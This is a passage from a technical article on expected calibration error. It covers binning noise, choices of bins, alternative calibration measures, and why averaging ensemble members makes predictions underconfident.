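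Measuring ECE on new test sets wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would give similar wrong values. With 10,000 cases and 15 bins, this classifier's ECE varies by only about 0.2 percentage points around 0.9%.

The better calibrated a classifier is, the more noise inflates its ECE. If a bin's true gap is zero, the expected measured gap is 0.80 standard deviations of the noise. If the true gap is two standard deviations, the expected measured gap is only slightly larger, at 2.02, because chance rarely reverses the gap's sign and so upward and downward errors nearly cancel.

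Roelofs and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where they knew the true error. For each of ten image networks, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each level of confidence. These curves let them calculate the true calibration error exactly and draw as many artificial test sets as they liked. The ECE exceeded the true error most when the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. With 15 equal-width bins and 5,000 cases, it could still be off by 2%. This is close to the error expected from the argument above. They used squared gaps, for which the noise is about $\sqrt{B\,p(1-p)/n}$. In one of their two settings, the predicted probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6 and the formula gives 2.2%.

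With 200 cases, an ECE of 12% could correspond to a true calibration error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Roelofs and colleagues also examined how many cases are needed to detect miscalibration at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a true error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

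These numbers don't undermine the main finding of 2017. Roelofs and colleagues computed an ECE of 20% for the 110-layer ResNet on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, and noise of a percentage point or two can't explain that. Small values are more doubtful, and they matter most when researchers compare methods that have already been recalibrated. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose among three recalibration methods. The choice agreed with their best estimate of the true error for only three networks, about as often as a random choice would, though ten networks is a small sample.

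### How many bins to use

More bins mean less cancellation and more noise, so there should be a best number in between. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) worked out how it grows with the size of the test set in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. For two classes and equal-width bins, they proved that the expected difference between the ECE and the true calibration error is at most

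$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

The first term covers cancellation. The number $L$ limits how steeply the true accuracy can change with confidence; if $L$ is 1, accuracy changes by no more than the confidence does. Narrower bins leave less room for predictions with very different gaps to end up together, so this term shrinks as $B$ grows. The second term covers noise and has the same $\sqrt{B/n}$ as before. Setting the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives

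$$B = \big(2(1+L)\big)^{2/3}\left(\frac{n}{2\ln 2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of $n$, so it doubles when there are eight times as many test cases. Equal-mass bins have a slightly different bound, but the best number of them grows at the same rate. With the best number of bins, the remaining error shrinks only as $1/n^{1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

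This result describes growth and isn't meant for choosing an exact number of bins. For $L = 1$ and 10,000 cases the formula gives 49 bins, but the bound is then 0.12, much larger than the errors in the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues. With a bound this loose, the number of bins that minimises it may not minimise the actual error. The proof also assumes that the classifier doesn't give many cases exactly the same confidence.

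Experiments support the general direction. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, tried using the square root of $n$ and concluded that it grows slightly too fast, which fits a cube root. (For 500 cases, the square root is 22 and the cube root 8.)

The best number of bins also depends on the true calibration error, which is the quantity being estimated. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, there are no true gaps between confidence and accuracy to cancel within a bin, so additional bins only add noise. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, four or fewer bins were best for such a classifier, even with large test sets. A badly calibrated classifier needs more, so no single number of bins is best for comparing two methods with different degrees of miscalibration.

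*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) computed the ECE of 117,702 trained image networks from an existing collection, using nine different numbers of bins, from 5 to 500, before and after fitting a temperature. Before fitting, the ECE rose only moderately with the number of bins. After fitting, it doubled between 15 and 100 bins and was five times as large at 500. Pure noise would have grown by factors of 2.6 and 5.8 over the same ranges. This suggests that once a temperature had removed most of the miscalibration, much of what the ECE measured was noise.

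After temperature scaling, the networks' ranking at 100 bins also had almost no correlation with their ranking at 500. Tao and colleagues recommend checking recalibrated networks with a range of bin numbers. That seems sensible, although few researchers would choose as many as 500 bins, which leaves an average of only 16 cases per bin with a test set of this size (8,000 images for CIFAR-10).

The benchmark also contains some evidence in favour of the ECE, which ranked networks with different layouts much as most other measures did, including NLL and the Brier score. This is compatible with the faults described above, since differences between networks can be far larger than the errors in measuring them.

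### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Binning schemes also differ in where they place the bin edges. Equal-width binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Equal-mass binning sorts the predictions by confidence and splits them into groups of the same size, so the edges depend on the data.

The choice of bins matters most when confidences cluster near 1, as they do for accurate networks and ensembles. Roelofs and colleagues fitted a curve to the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and it puts about 93% of them above 0.933, where the highest of 15 equal-width bins begins. The ECE then consists mostly of the gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin, and the other 14 bins share about 7% of the predictions. The lowest bin, which ends at 0.067, is always empty because with ten classes the largest probability can't be below 0.1. Nixon and colleagues likewise observe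 that typically only one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins contribute much to the ECE.

With equal-mass bins, about 14 of the 15 would lie above 0.933, so they can show differences among confident predictions that a single wide bin would average out. But one bin would have to hold every prediction below 0.933. Images with confidences of 0.4 and 0.9 would fall in the same bin, and if the network is underconfident on the first kind and overconfident on the second, the gaps cancel. Someone who uses the probabilities to decide which cases to send to a human expert probably cares most about these less confident predictions.

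The two kinds of bins also differ in how much noise they let in. Suppose a perfectly calibrated ensemble makes 10,000 predictions, 9,000 with a confidence close to 0.99 and 1,000 spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. Ten equal-width bins put the 9,000 in the top bin and 250 in each of the four below it. Ten equal-mass bins put the 1,000 doubtful predictions in one bin and divide the rest among nine. The true error is zero, but the expected ECE is roughly:

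| | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute gaps (the usual ECE) | 0.30% | 0.34% |
| Squared gaps | 0.89% | 0.54% |

With squared gaps, every occupied bin adds about $p(1-p)/n$ to the expected total before the square root. A bin with few predictions has a noisier gap but a smaller weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the equal-width case, the four sparse bins cause nearly all of the noise because they hold the doubtful predictions, for which $p(1-p)$ is much larger than for confident ones. With absolute gaps, a sparse bin contributes less, and the advantage of equal-mass bins disappears in this example.

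This may help explain why studies disagree. Roelofs and colleagues, who used squared gaps throughout, found that equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for all three binned measures they tried. The advantage was clear on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the confidences cluster near 1, and smaller on ImageNet, where they are more spread out. Posocco and Bonnefoy, who used absolute gaps, found that equal-mass bins on their own did worse for the confidence of the predicted class.

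Posocco and Bonnefoy trained 540 simple classifiers, such as logistic regressions and random forests, on artificial data with two, five or seven classes, and calculated each one's true calibration error from two million further cases. They then estimated that error from samples of only 30 to 500 cases, and judged each type of bin by the 95th percentile of its estimation error. This penalises highly variable estimates, whereas Roelofs and colleagues also measured variation but compared the types of bins mainly by their bias. Posocco and Bonnefoy suspect that equal-mass bins did worse because their edges shift from sample to sample. Above 300 cases, many of the methods performed about equally well. For an accurate ensemble with thousands of test cases, the results of Roelofs and colleagues are probably the better guide, though repeating them with absolute gaps would be useful.

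Another argument for equal-mass bins is that they make rankings of recalibration methods depend less on the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues applied several of these methods to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked them with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. Even 0.59 is not high, so the method that ranks first with 15 bins may not rank first with 30.

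A method can also get a lower ECE because it was tuned with the same kind of bins. Nixon and colleagues fitted the temperature of an ImageNet network by minimising various measures of calibration error. The resulting ECE averaged 3.2% when those measures used equal-width bins and 4.8% when they used equal-mass bins. But the ECE was itself computed with equal-width bins, so the lower average doesn't show that the temperatures fitted with equal-width bins were better.

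Equal-mass bins can work poorly when researchers measure calibration error for every class, not just the predicted one. With 120 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, so very few bins cover the large ones. On a version of ImageNet with 120 classes, Tao and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by per-class error with equal-mass bins was negatively correlated with their ranking by other, widely accepted measures.

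### Confidences piled on a few values

The discussion so far assumes that confidences vary smoothly, but some classifiers report only a few distinct values. For these classifiers, a small shift in a bin edge can move hundreds of predictions into another bin.

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.85 to half its predictions, of which 90% are correct, and 0.90 to the other half, of which 80% are correct. With ten equal-width bins that include their upper edges, both values fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The mean confidence there is 0.875 and the accuracy is 0.85, so the ECE is 0.025. With 15 bins, an edge at 0.867 separates the two values, and the ECE is 0.075. The ECE is also 0.075 with ten bins that include their lower edges, because 0.90 then falls in the next bin up, but few papers mention which edge they include.

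Language models that state their confidence in words behave like this. In *Beyond 0–100* (2026), Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions and to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-5.2 used only 23 different numbers. The three most common made up 83% of its answers, and 41% of the time it said 95. (It was right in 89% of those cases.)

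Its ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. These values, from the paper's table, rise by 24% between 10 and 20 bins, although the paper's text gives the change as up to about 13%. For another model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, the ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145, or 26%. Since using 20 equal-width bins splits each of the 10 in two, the increase must come from gaps between confidence and accuracy that had cancelled in the wider bins.

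Changing the type of bin had a larger effect. The ECE of GPT-5.2 fell from 0.082 to 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. The lower figure isn't obviously a better estimate, because each equal-mass bin should hold 100 of the 1,000 answers, but about 400 answers have the same confidence of 95, and no bin edge can separate identical values. A program must either split them arbitrarily among several bins or use bins of unequal size. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20, the two types of bins gave similar ECEs of 0.054 and 0.048.

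For confidences like these, one could also skip the bins and compare each stated value with the accuracy of the predictions that received it, as in the example with two classifiers. This removes the edge effects, but the accuracies for rarely used values would still be very noisy. Edge effects mostly concern classifiers that round their probabilities or state them in words, because averages of softmax probabilities are rarely equal.

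### When the bins change little

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) got much steadier results in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. Segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. They trained ensembles of five networks on street scenes, aerial photographs and brain scans, and compared recalibration methods on the ensembles' predictions. They computed ECE with 50 equal-width bins and repeated a representative part of the comparison with 20, 30 and 40. The ECE barely changed for most methods, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

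These results use far more data than the GPT-5.2 results. A single street scene in this dataset has about two million pixels, while the language model was tested on 1,000 questions. For two million independent predictions in 50 bins, the noise formula gives an ECE of about 0.1%. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so the real noise must be larger, but the results are also averages over many images. Unlike the language model's probabilities, a segmentation network's vary almost continuously, so moving a bin edge slightly reassigns only a small share of the pixels.

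Even with plenty of data, a calibration measure can depend on the number of bins. The same study also averaged the gaps over all occupied bins without weighting them by size, so a bin with a handful of pixels counted as much as one with a million. This average changed more with the number of bins than the ECE did, because additional bins create more nearly empty ones. The ECE was steady partly because it weights bins by size, which gives nearly empty bins little effect on the result.

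The contrast between the two studies is in the size of the ECE, since Dai and Wang's ranking was also stable. For both models they tested with several numbers of bins, the 0–20 scale gave the lowest ECE, followed by the 0–50 scale and then the standard 0–100 scale, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. Adding bins raised all the values together. A 24% change in the ECE matters to someone deciding how far to trust GPT-5.2's stated confidence, but it did not affect which scale had the lowest ECE.

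In the studies of recalibrated networks by Nixon and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, rankings changed with the choice of bins. Recalibration had made the true errors small and probably similar, so differences in noise and cancellation could determine the order. Suppose two ensembles have true errors of 8% and 3%. With 10,000 test cases, almost any reasonable choice of bins will rank them correctly. If temperature scaling reduces both errors to below 1%, they are at the level of the error that a perfectly calibrated classifier shows by chance with 15 bins, and the order may depend on the bins as much as on the ensembles.

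## What expected calibration error leaves out and what has been proposed instead

Even a perfect estimate of the calibration error would be a poor guide to which classifier to use. In the example with two classifiers, someone choosing by ECE would prefer a single classifier to the average, although the average has the better NLL and Brier score, and would see no reason to prefer either classifier to a forecaster who always answers 0.5:

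| | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each classifier | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.096 | 0.131 | 0.429 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

### How a useless forecast can win

The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier that ignores its inputs and always reports the overall class frequencies can reach an ECE of zero. With unlimited data, the true probabilities also get zero. On a finite test set, the constant forecast usually gets the lower ECE because all its predictions fall in one bin, so noise creates a single gap between confidence and accuracy rather than several that add up. The perfectly calibrated classifier from the previous section, with 10,000 test cases and confidences around 0.9, gets an ECE of about 0.9% in 15 bins from noise alone. Replacing every confidence with the mean confidence lowers the ECE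 to about 0.24%.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that this kind of replacement never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes, and that the same holds for the other calibration measures in use. They also construct a measure for two-class forecasts without this fault. It splits the predictions at a random boundary between 0 and 1, adds up prediction minus outcome on each side, squares the two totals and averages over all boundaries. The noise in a squared total comes only from the outcomes, so a forecaster can't reduce it by changing the predictions. The usual binned error divides by the size of each bin, which makes the noise depend on how many bins the predictions occupy. But the new measure still measures only calibration, and with enough data it too would rank the two classifiers above their average.

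Checking accuracy alongside the ECE doesn't help much. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, kept its predicted classes, and replaced every confidence with the network's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They used the other 40,000 to compare this with real recalibration methods, including histogram binning, which replaces predicted probabilities with the frequencies in bins of held-out data.

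| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged network | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence has by far the best ECE, with no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't indicate which images the network is likely to get wrong. The NLL and the Brier score both reveal this problem. They also reveal problems with histogram binning, a pattern that also appears in the CalArena benchmark. Chidambaram and Ge name two well-known studies of how ensembling affects calibration that reported only accuracy and variants of the ECE. They don't dispute those studies' findings, but they want new work always to include a proper score.

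### The probabilities that the ECE ignores

The usual ECE uses only the largest probability in each prediction. A doctor may also care about the second or third most likely disease, and those probabilities matter more when labels are noisy. Nixon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits after assigning some of the labels at random. As they randomised more labels, the ECE left out more probabilities above 0.1.

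Pooling the classes can hide errors too. On ImageNet, histogram binning cut the ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%. When Nixon and colleagues computed the same error separately for each predicted class and averaged the results, it fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. Much of the 18.1% may be noise, since ImageNet's validation set has just 50 images per class, but the difference is large enough that the 1.5% seems to understate the error.

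### Does an infinite temperature minimise the ECE?

In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues made the stronger objection that ECE-like scores cannot be optimised directly. They argued that a model minimises these scores by giving every class the same probability, so the best temperature would be infinite. This is true of some ECE-like scores, but not of the most common one.

A uniform prediction also has zero error under measures that check each class separately, provided the classes are equally common, because it gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$ and each occurs with frequency $1/C$. If one of ten classes makes up half the cases, the gap for that class is 0.4. Even on balanced data, the error at a very high but finite temperature depends on the bins, because the probabilities still differ very slightly. Equal-width bins normally put them all together, and the error approaches zero.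 Equal-mass bins separate them by those slight differences. For one classifier from the example, two equal-mass bins would hold probabilities just below and just above 0.5, with label 1 occurring 20% and 80% of the time, so the error stays near 0.3.

For the usual top-label ECE the claim fails. Dividing the logits by a finite temperature preserves their order, so the predicted class doesn't change and neither does the accuracy $A$. Meanwhile the confidence falls towards $1/C$, and

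$$\text{ECE} \to A - \frac{1}{C} \quad \text{as } T \to \infty$$

As the temperature grows, the ECE approaches the accuracy minus $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For a network that is right 80% of the time on ten classes, this limit is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For the averaged prediction in the example, it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, three times the original ECE. At exactly infinite temperature all classes tie, and a program that then always picks the first class is right in $1/C$ of cases if the classes are balanced, so the ECE is zero. A search over finite temperatures would never approach this value, because the ECE drops to zero only at infinity. Nixon and colleagues fitted temperatures by minimising the ECE and found that the best value differed from the one that minimises NLL.

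The worry behind the claim is still reasonable. A recalibration method with more freedom than a single temperature can give every prediction the same confidence, as in the previous table, and minimising the ECE would push it towards doing so.

### Measures that include every class

Nixon and colleagues proposed three replacements that cover all the probabilities. The static calibration error (SCE) computes a binned error for each of the $K$ classes and averages them:

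$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k}\sum_{b} n_{bk}\,\big|\text{freq}(b,k)-\text{conf}(b,k)\big|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of cases whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$, conf is their average probability for that class, and freq is how often the class occurs among them. The paper states that, with unlimited data and bins, the SCE is zero only for a calibrated model. This is true for classwise calibration but not for stronger kinds. The predictions for the 40 cases in the first section are classwise calibrated and have an SCE of 0, but their top-label ECE is 2.5%.

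The SCE also shrinks as classes are added. The predicted probabilities sum to 1 over the $K$ classes, and so do the frequencies, so the gaps total at most 2 and the SCE is at most $2/K$. With a thousand classes, it can't exceed 0.002.

The adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses equal-mass bins for each class. Near-zero probabilities can fill most of these bins, so the thresholded version (TACE) drops all probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01 or 0.001. This keeps the substantial second and third guesses but adds another arbitrary setting. With a thousand classes and a cutoff of 0.01, a uniform prediction gets a TACE of zero because all its probabilities are dropped.

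Ashukha and colleagues tested TACE on ensembles built in different ways from a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, with each ensemble at its best temperature. The ranking of the ensemble methods changed with the cutoff and with the number of bins. One likely reason is that a method that spreads its probability more widely has more values above the cutoff, so the same cutoff removes a smaller share of them. They concluded that TACE can be useful for examining one model but not for comparing several.

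The choice among these measures matters as much as their settings. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 by 32 variants of calibration error, and six methods came first on at least one variant. Temperature scaling came first on four variants, all of which, like the ECE, use equal-width bins, consider only the top label and pool the classes.

### Removing the noise from squared gaps

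The noise in a binned error has a simple source if one squares the gaps. Let $u_i = c_i - p_i$ be the difference between outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and confidence. Squaring a bin's total multiplies every $u_i$ by every other, but also by itself, and the terms $u_i^2$ are positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The debiased estimator leaves them out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\neq j \,\in\, b} u_i u_j$$

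For two independent cases, the expected product $u_i u_j$ is the product of their expected gaps, which is zero under perfect calibration, so chance gaps no longer inflate the estimate on average. The estimate can be negative. For example, four predictions of 0.75, three of them correct, give −0.0625. The estimator needs bins, and gaps within a bin can still cancel.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, worked out how much this estimate varies between test sets. The answer differs by case. Its random error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a miscalibrated classifier and faster for a calibrated one, so their interval has to allow for both. The proof assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that the confidences cover their whole range. These are their 90% intervals for the square root of the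 error on CIFAR-100:

| | 40-layer DenseNet | 110-layer ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recalibration | 19.6–21.1% | 19.5–21.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3–6.0% | 4.9–6.6% |
| Focal loss (a different training loss) | 6.8–8.4% | 5.3–7.0% |

For the DenseNet, temperature scaling is clearly better than focal loss. For the ResNet, the intervals overlap almost completely, so the point estimates of 5.8% and 6.2% don't show which method is better.

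Many papers get their error bars from the bootstrap, which recomputes a measure on random resamples of the test set. In simulations with 100 cases, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often than they should when that error was small. This is probably because resamples contain duplicates, and two copies of the same case bring back the $u_i^2$ terms that the estimator was meant to leave out. The choice of interval can change the conclusion. For an ensemble that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data, the estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3% suggests miscalibration, but the new interval of 0 to 8.3% is consistent with perfect calibration.

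### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-SWEEP, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the previous number of bins. Accuracy should rise with confidence, so such a fall is probably noise from bins that are too small.

In their simulations, the bias of this estimate was on average about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimate, although the debiased estimate did better when the classifier was perfectly calibrated. Using ECE-SWEEP to choose a recalibration method also gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven of ten networks, compared with three for the ordinary ECE. I find this less convincing because the curves that supplied the "true" errors all had accuracy rising with confidence, which is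 what ECE-SWEEP assumes.

ECE-SWEEP can underestimate calibration error when its assumption fails. The previous section described a classifier that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.85 and 80% of the time at 0.90. With two bins, accuracy already falls as confidence rises, so ECE-SWEEP uses one bin and gives an error of 2.5%, although the true error is 7.5%. The method remains in use, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) relies on it for all its calibration measurements.

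### Doing without bins

A small change in predictions can move them across a bin edge and make the binned calibration error jump. The exact calibration error, computed without bins, can also jump. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day and it rains on half the days, so the error is zero. If the forecasts change to 49.9% on the days when it rains and 50.1% on the others, the exact calibration error rises to about 50%. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid such jumps by averaging the differences between outcome and prediction over neighbouring predictions, with weights that decrease with distance along a bell curve. In the rain example, the two forecasts are so close that the differences nearly cancel, and the smoothed error stays near zero.

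The smoothed error is related to how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. The width of the bell curve replaces the bin width. The method's software sets this width automatically, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with binned ones. At that width, the smoothed error only loosely bounds the distance to calibration. For example, a smoothed error of 0.08 places the distance between about 0.004 and 0.13.

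Cumulative measures have no width to set. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the cases by confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c_i - p_i)$$

On a plot of $C_k$, a flat stretch means good calibration and a slope shows the size of the gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure is the curve's largest distance from zero, and the Kuiper measure is its highest point minus its lowest, including its starting point at zero. For the averaged prediction in the example, the curve is flat over the 32% of cases with a confidence of 0.5 and then climbs to 0.096, so both measures are 0.096, the same as the ECE.

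Noise affects these measures less than it affects ECE. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 10,000 cases and confidences around 0.9, the expected Kuiper measure is about 0.5%, compared with an ECE of 0.9% in 15 bins and 2.4% in 100. However, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the less confident half of the predictions are underconfident by 0.1 and the more confident half are overconfident by 0.1, the curve rises to 0.05 and returns to zero. The Kuiper measure is therefore 0.05, although the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The measure would be smaller still if the errors changed direction more often as confidence increased.

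### Fitting a recalibration model

The newest proposal treats calibration error as the improvement that the best possible recalibration would bring, an idea introduced in the discussion of proper scores. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a recalibration model on four fifths of the test set, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. No fitted model can improve predictions more than the best possible recalibration, so on average the estimate is never above the true error.

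With the Brier score this gives the squared error. To get the absolute gaps of the ECE, they use a different loss for each prediction. In the two-class case, each held-out case contributes

$$\text{sign}\big(g(p_i)-p_i\big)\,(c_i-p_i)$$

where $g(p_i)$ is the recalibrated probability. If the model is right about whether $p_i$ is too low or too high, the average contribution is the size of the gap. If it is wrong, the gap counts negatively. The model therefore needs to get only the direction right, which is easiest where the gap is large.

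They tested the method on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data, drawing artificial labels from known probabilities so they could calculate the true errors. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, though it typically recovered only about 70% of the absolute error. With two classes, its advantage was small. The ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with it for absolute gaps, and estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data were better at ranking the eight models for each dataset. Top-label calibration also has only two outcomes, right or wrong, so someone who only wants to rank ensembles by top-label calibration may gain little from the new method.

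### The case for the ECE, and how to report it

An ECE of 5% means that confidence and accuracy differ by about five percentage points on average, while an NLL of 0.43 cannot be interpreted this way. The ECE also separates calibration from accuracy, which the NLL and the Brier score do not. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues that complex models can get a low loss by being accurate rather than calibrated, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. In the example, the average has the better Brier score, but that score does not show that its 80% predictions come true 94% of the time, which matters to anyone who acts on those probabilities. The constant forecast is therefore a stronger argument against using the ECE alone than against using it at all.

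Reporting the ECE with several numbers and types of bins would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the binning. Intervals computed by resampling would show whether a difference between methods is larger than chance variation, especially if every method is evaluated on the same cases in each resample. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does much of this. It reports the ECE with equal-width and equal-mass bins, and a smoothed ECE with intervals from 1,000 paired resamples.

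But intervals around the ordinary ECE don't remove its upward bias. For the perfectly calibrated classifier with 10,000 cases, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 1.3% and exclude the true value of zero. When the calibration error is small, the debiased estimate with its own interval is safer. No choice of bins or intervals would have revealed the problem with the network that gave every image the same confidence, which had an excellent ECE but more than twice the NLL of the original network.

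## Why averaging makes predictions less confident

Averaging the two calibrated classifiers in the example gave an ECE of 0.096. This is because when both classifiers give the same class a probability of 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but they are right 94.1% of the time.

The 94.1% comes from multiplying odds. A signal that matches the label 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1 for the label it indicates. Two independent signals that agree give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%. The second signal is additional evidence, so agreement should raise the probability above 0.8. An arithmetic mean can't raise it, because the mean of two numbers is never larger than both of them.

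Multiplying the odds would make the combined prediction overconfident if the signals were not independent. Suppose the second classifier receives a copy of the first one's signal half the time and an independent signal otherwise. Both classifiers are still calibrated, but they now agree in 84% of cases and are right in 85.7% of those. The ECE of the average falls to 0.048, half its earlier value. It reaches zero only if the second signal is always a copy, in which case the second classifier adds no information.

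### A limit on the average's confidence

The same thing happens with any number of classes and members. An ensemble's confidence is the mean probability that its members give to the class the ensemble predicts. No member gives that class more than its own largest probability. Taking the mean over the members leads to an inequality that Wu and Gales use:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}$$

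The left side is the ensemble's confidence, and the right side is the members' mean confidence. They are equal if all members predict the same class. The ensemble can still be more confident than some of its members, since confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the same class average to 0.75. In the example, the mean confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.704 only because the classifiers sometimes disagree.

Lower confidence would do no harm if accuracy fell with it, but averaging usually raises accuracy. Let $A$ stand for accuracy and $C$ for mean confidence. Then

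$$A_{\text{ens}} - C_{\text{ens}} = (A_{\text{mem}} - C_{\text{mem}}) + (A_{\text{ens}} - A_{\text{mem}}) + (C_{\text{mem}} - C_{\text{ens}})$$

where "mem" marks the average over the members. The ensemble's underconfidence is the members' underconfidence plus the gain in accuracy plus the loss of confidence, and the loss of confidence is never negative. So if the members' confidence matches their accuracy overall, the ensemble is underconfident by at least its gain in accuracy. Wu and Gales prove the same point in reverse: if confidence matches accuracy overall for the members and also for the ensemble, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. The average in the example is no more accurate than its members (80% in each case), so lost confidence accounts for the whole gap of 0.096.

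### Entropy rises as well

The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, depends on all of its probabilities, whereas confidence depends only on the largest. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that entropy is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the entropy of an averaged prediction is therefore at least the mean entropy of its members' predictions.

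Whenever the members' predictions differ, the average prediction has strictly higher entropy than the members have on average, even if the confidence stays the same. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) average to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which has the same confidence but higher entropy.

Higher entropy means that the average is less confident, but not necessarily underconfident. To check for underconfidence, we can compare the entropy with the actual NLL, because the expected NLL equals the entropy when the probabilities are correct. In the example, each classifier has a mean entropy and an NLL of 0.500. Averaging raises the entropy to 0.562 but lowers the NLL to 0.429, so the averaged predictions are better than their probabilities imply.

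### An exact formula for two classes

Rahaman and Thiery make this comparison with squared errors, which leads to an exact formula. For an outcome $Y$ that is 1 or 0, they define the deviation from calibration as

$$\text{DC}(p) = E\big[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the Brier score, and the second is what the Brier score would be if the probabilities were correct. A negative DC means underconfidence and a positive one means overconfidence. Since $Y^2 = Y$, multiplying out gives

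$$(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (1-2p)(Y-p) = Y - p - 2pY + 2p^2$$

If $p$ is calibrated, $Y-p$ averages to zero among cases with the same $p$, so the DC is zero. A DC of zero doesn't imply calibration, because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others.

Now let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the members' probabilities for class 1, $w_1, \dots, w_M$ their weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and $\bar p$ the weighted mean. Every term in the last expression except $2p^2$ is linear in $p$ or doesn't involve it. Those terms come out the same whether we average the predictions or the members' DC values, so only the squares contribute to the difference:

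$$\text{DC}(\bar p) - \sum_i w_i\,\text{DC}(p_i) = 2E\Big[\bar p^{\,2} - \sum_i w_i p_i^2\Big] = -\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, E\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big]$$

The last step follows from multiplying out $(p_i - p_j)^2$ in the double sum. Averaging always lowers the DC by an amount that depends only on how much the members disagree.

In the example, both classifiers have a DC of zero. Their predictions differ by 0.6 in 32% of cases, so their mean squared difference is 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.1152. The pair occurs twice in the double sum, each time with a weight of 1/4, so the DC of the average is −0.0576. Calculating it directly from the definition also gives 0.1312 − 0.1888 = −0.0576.

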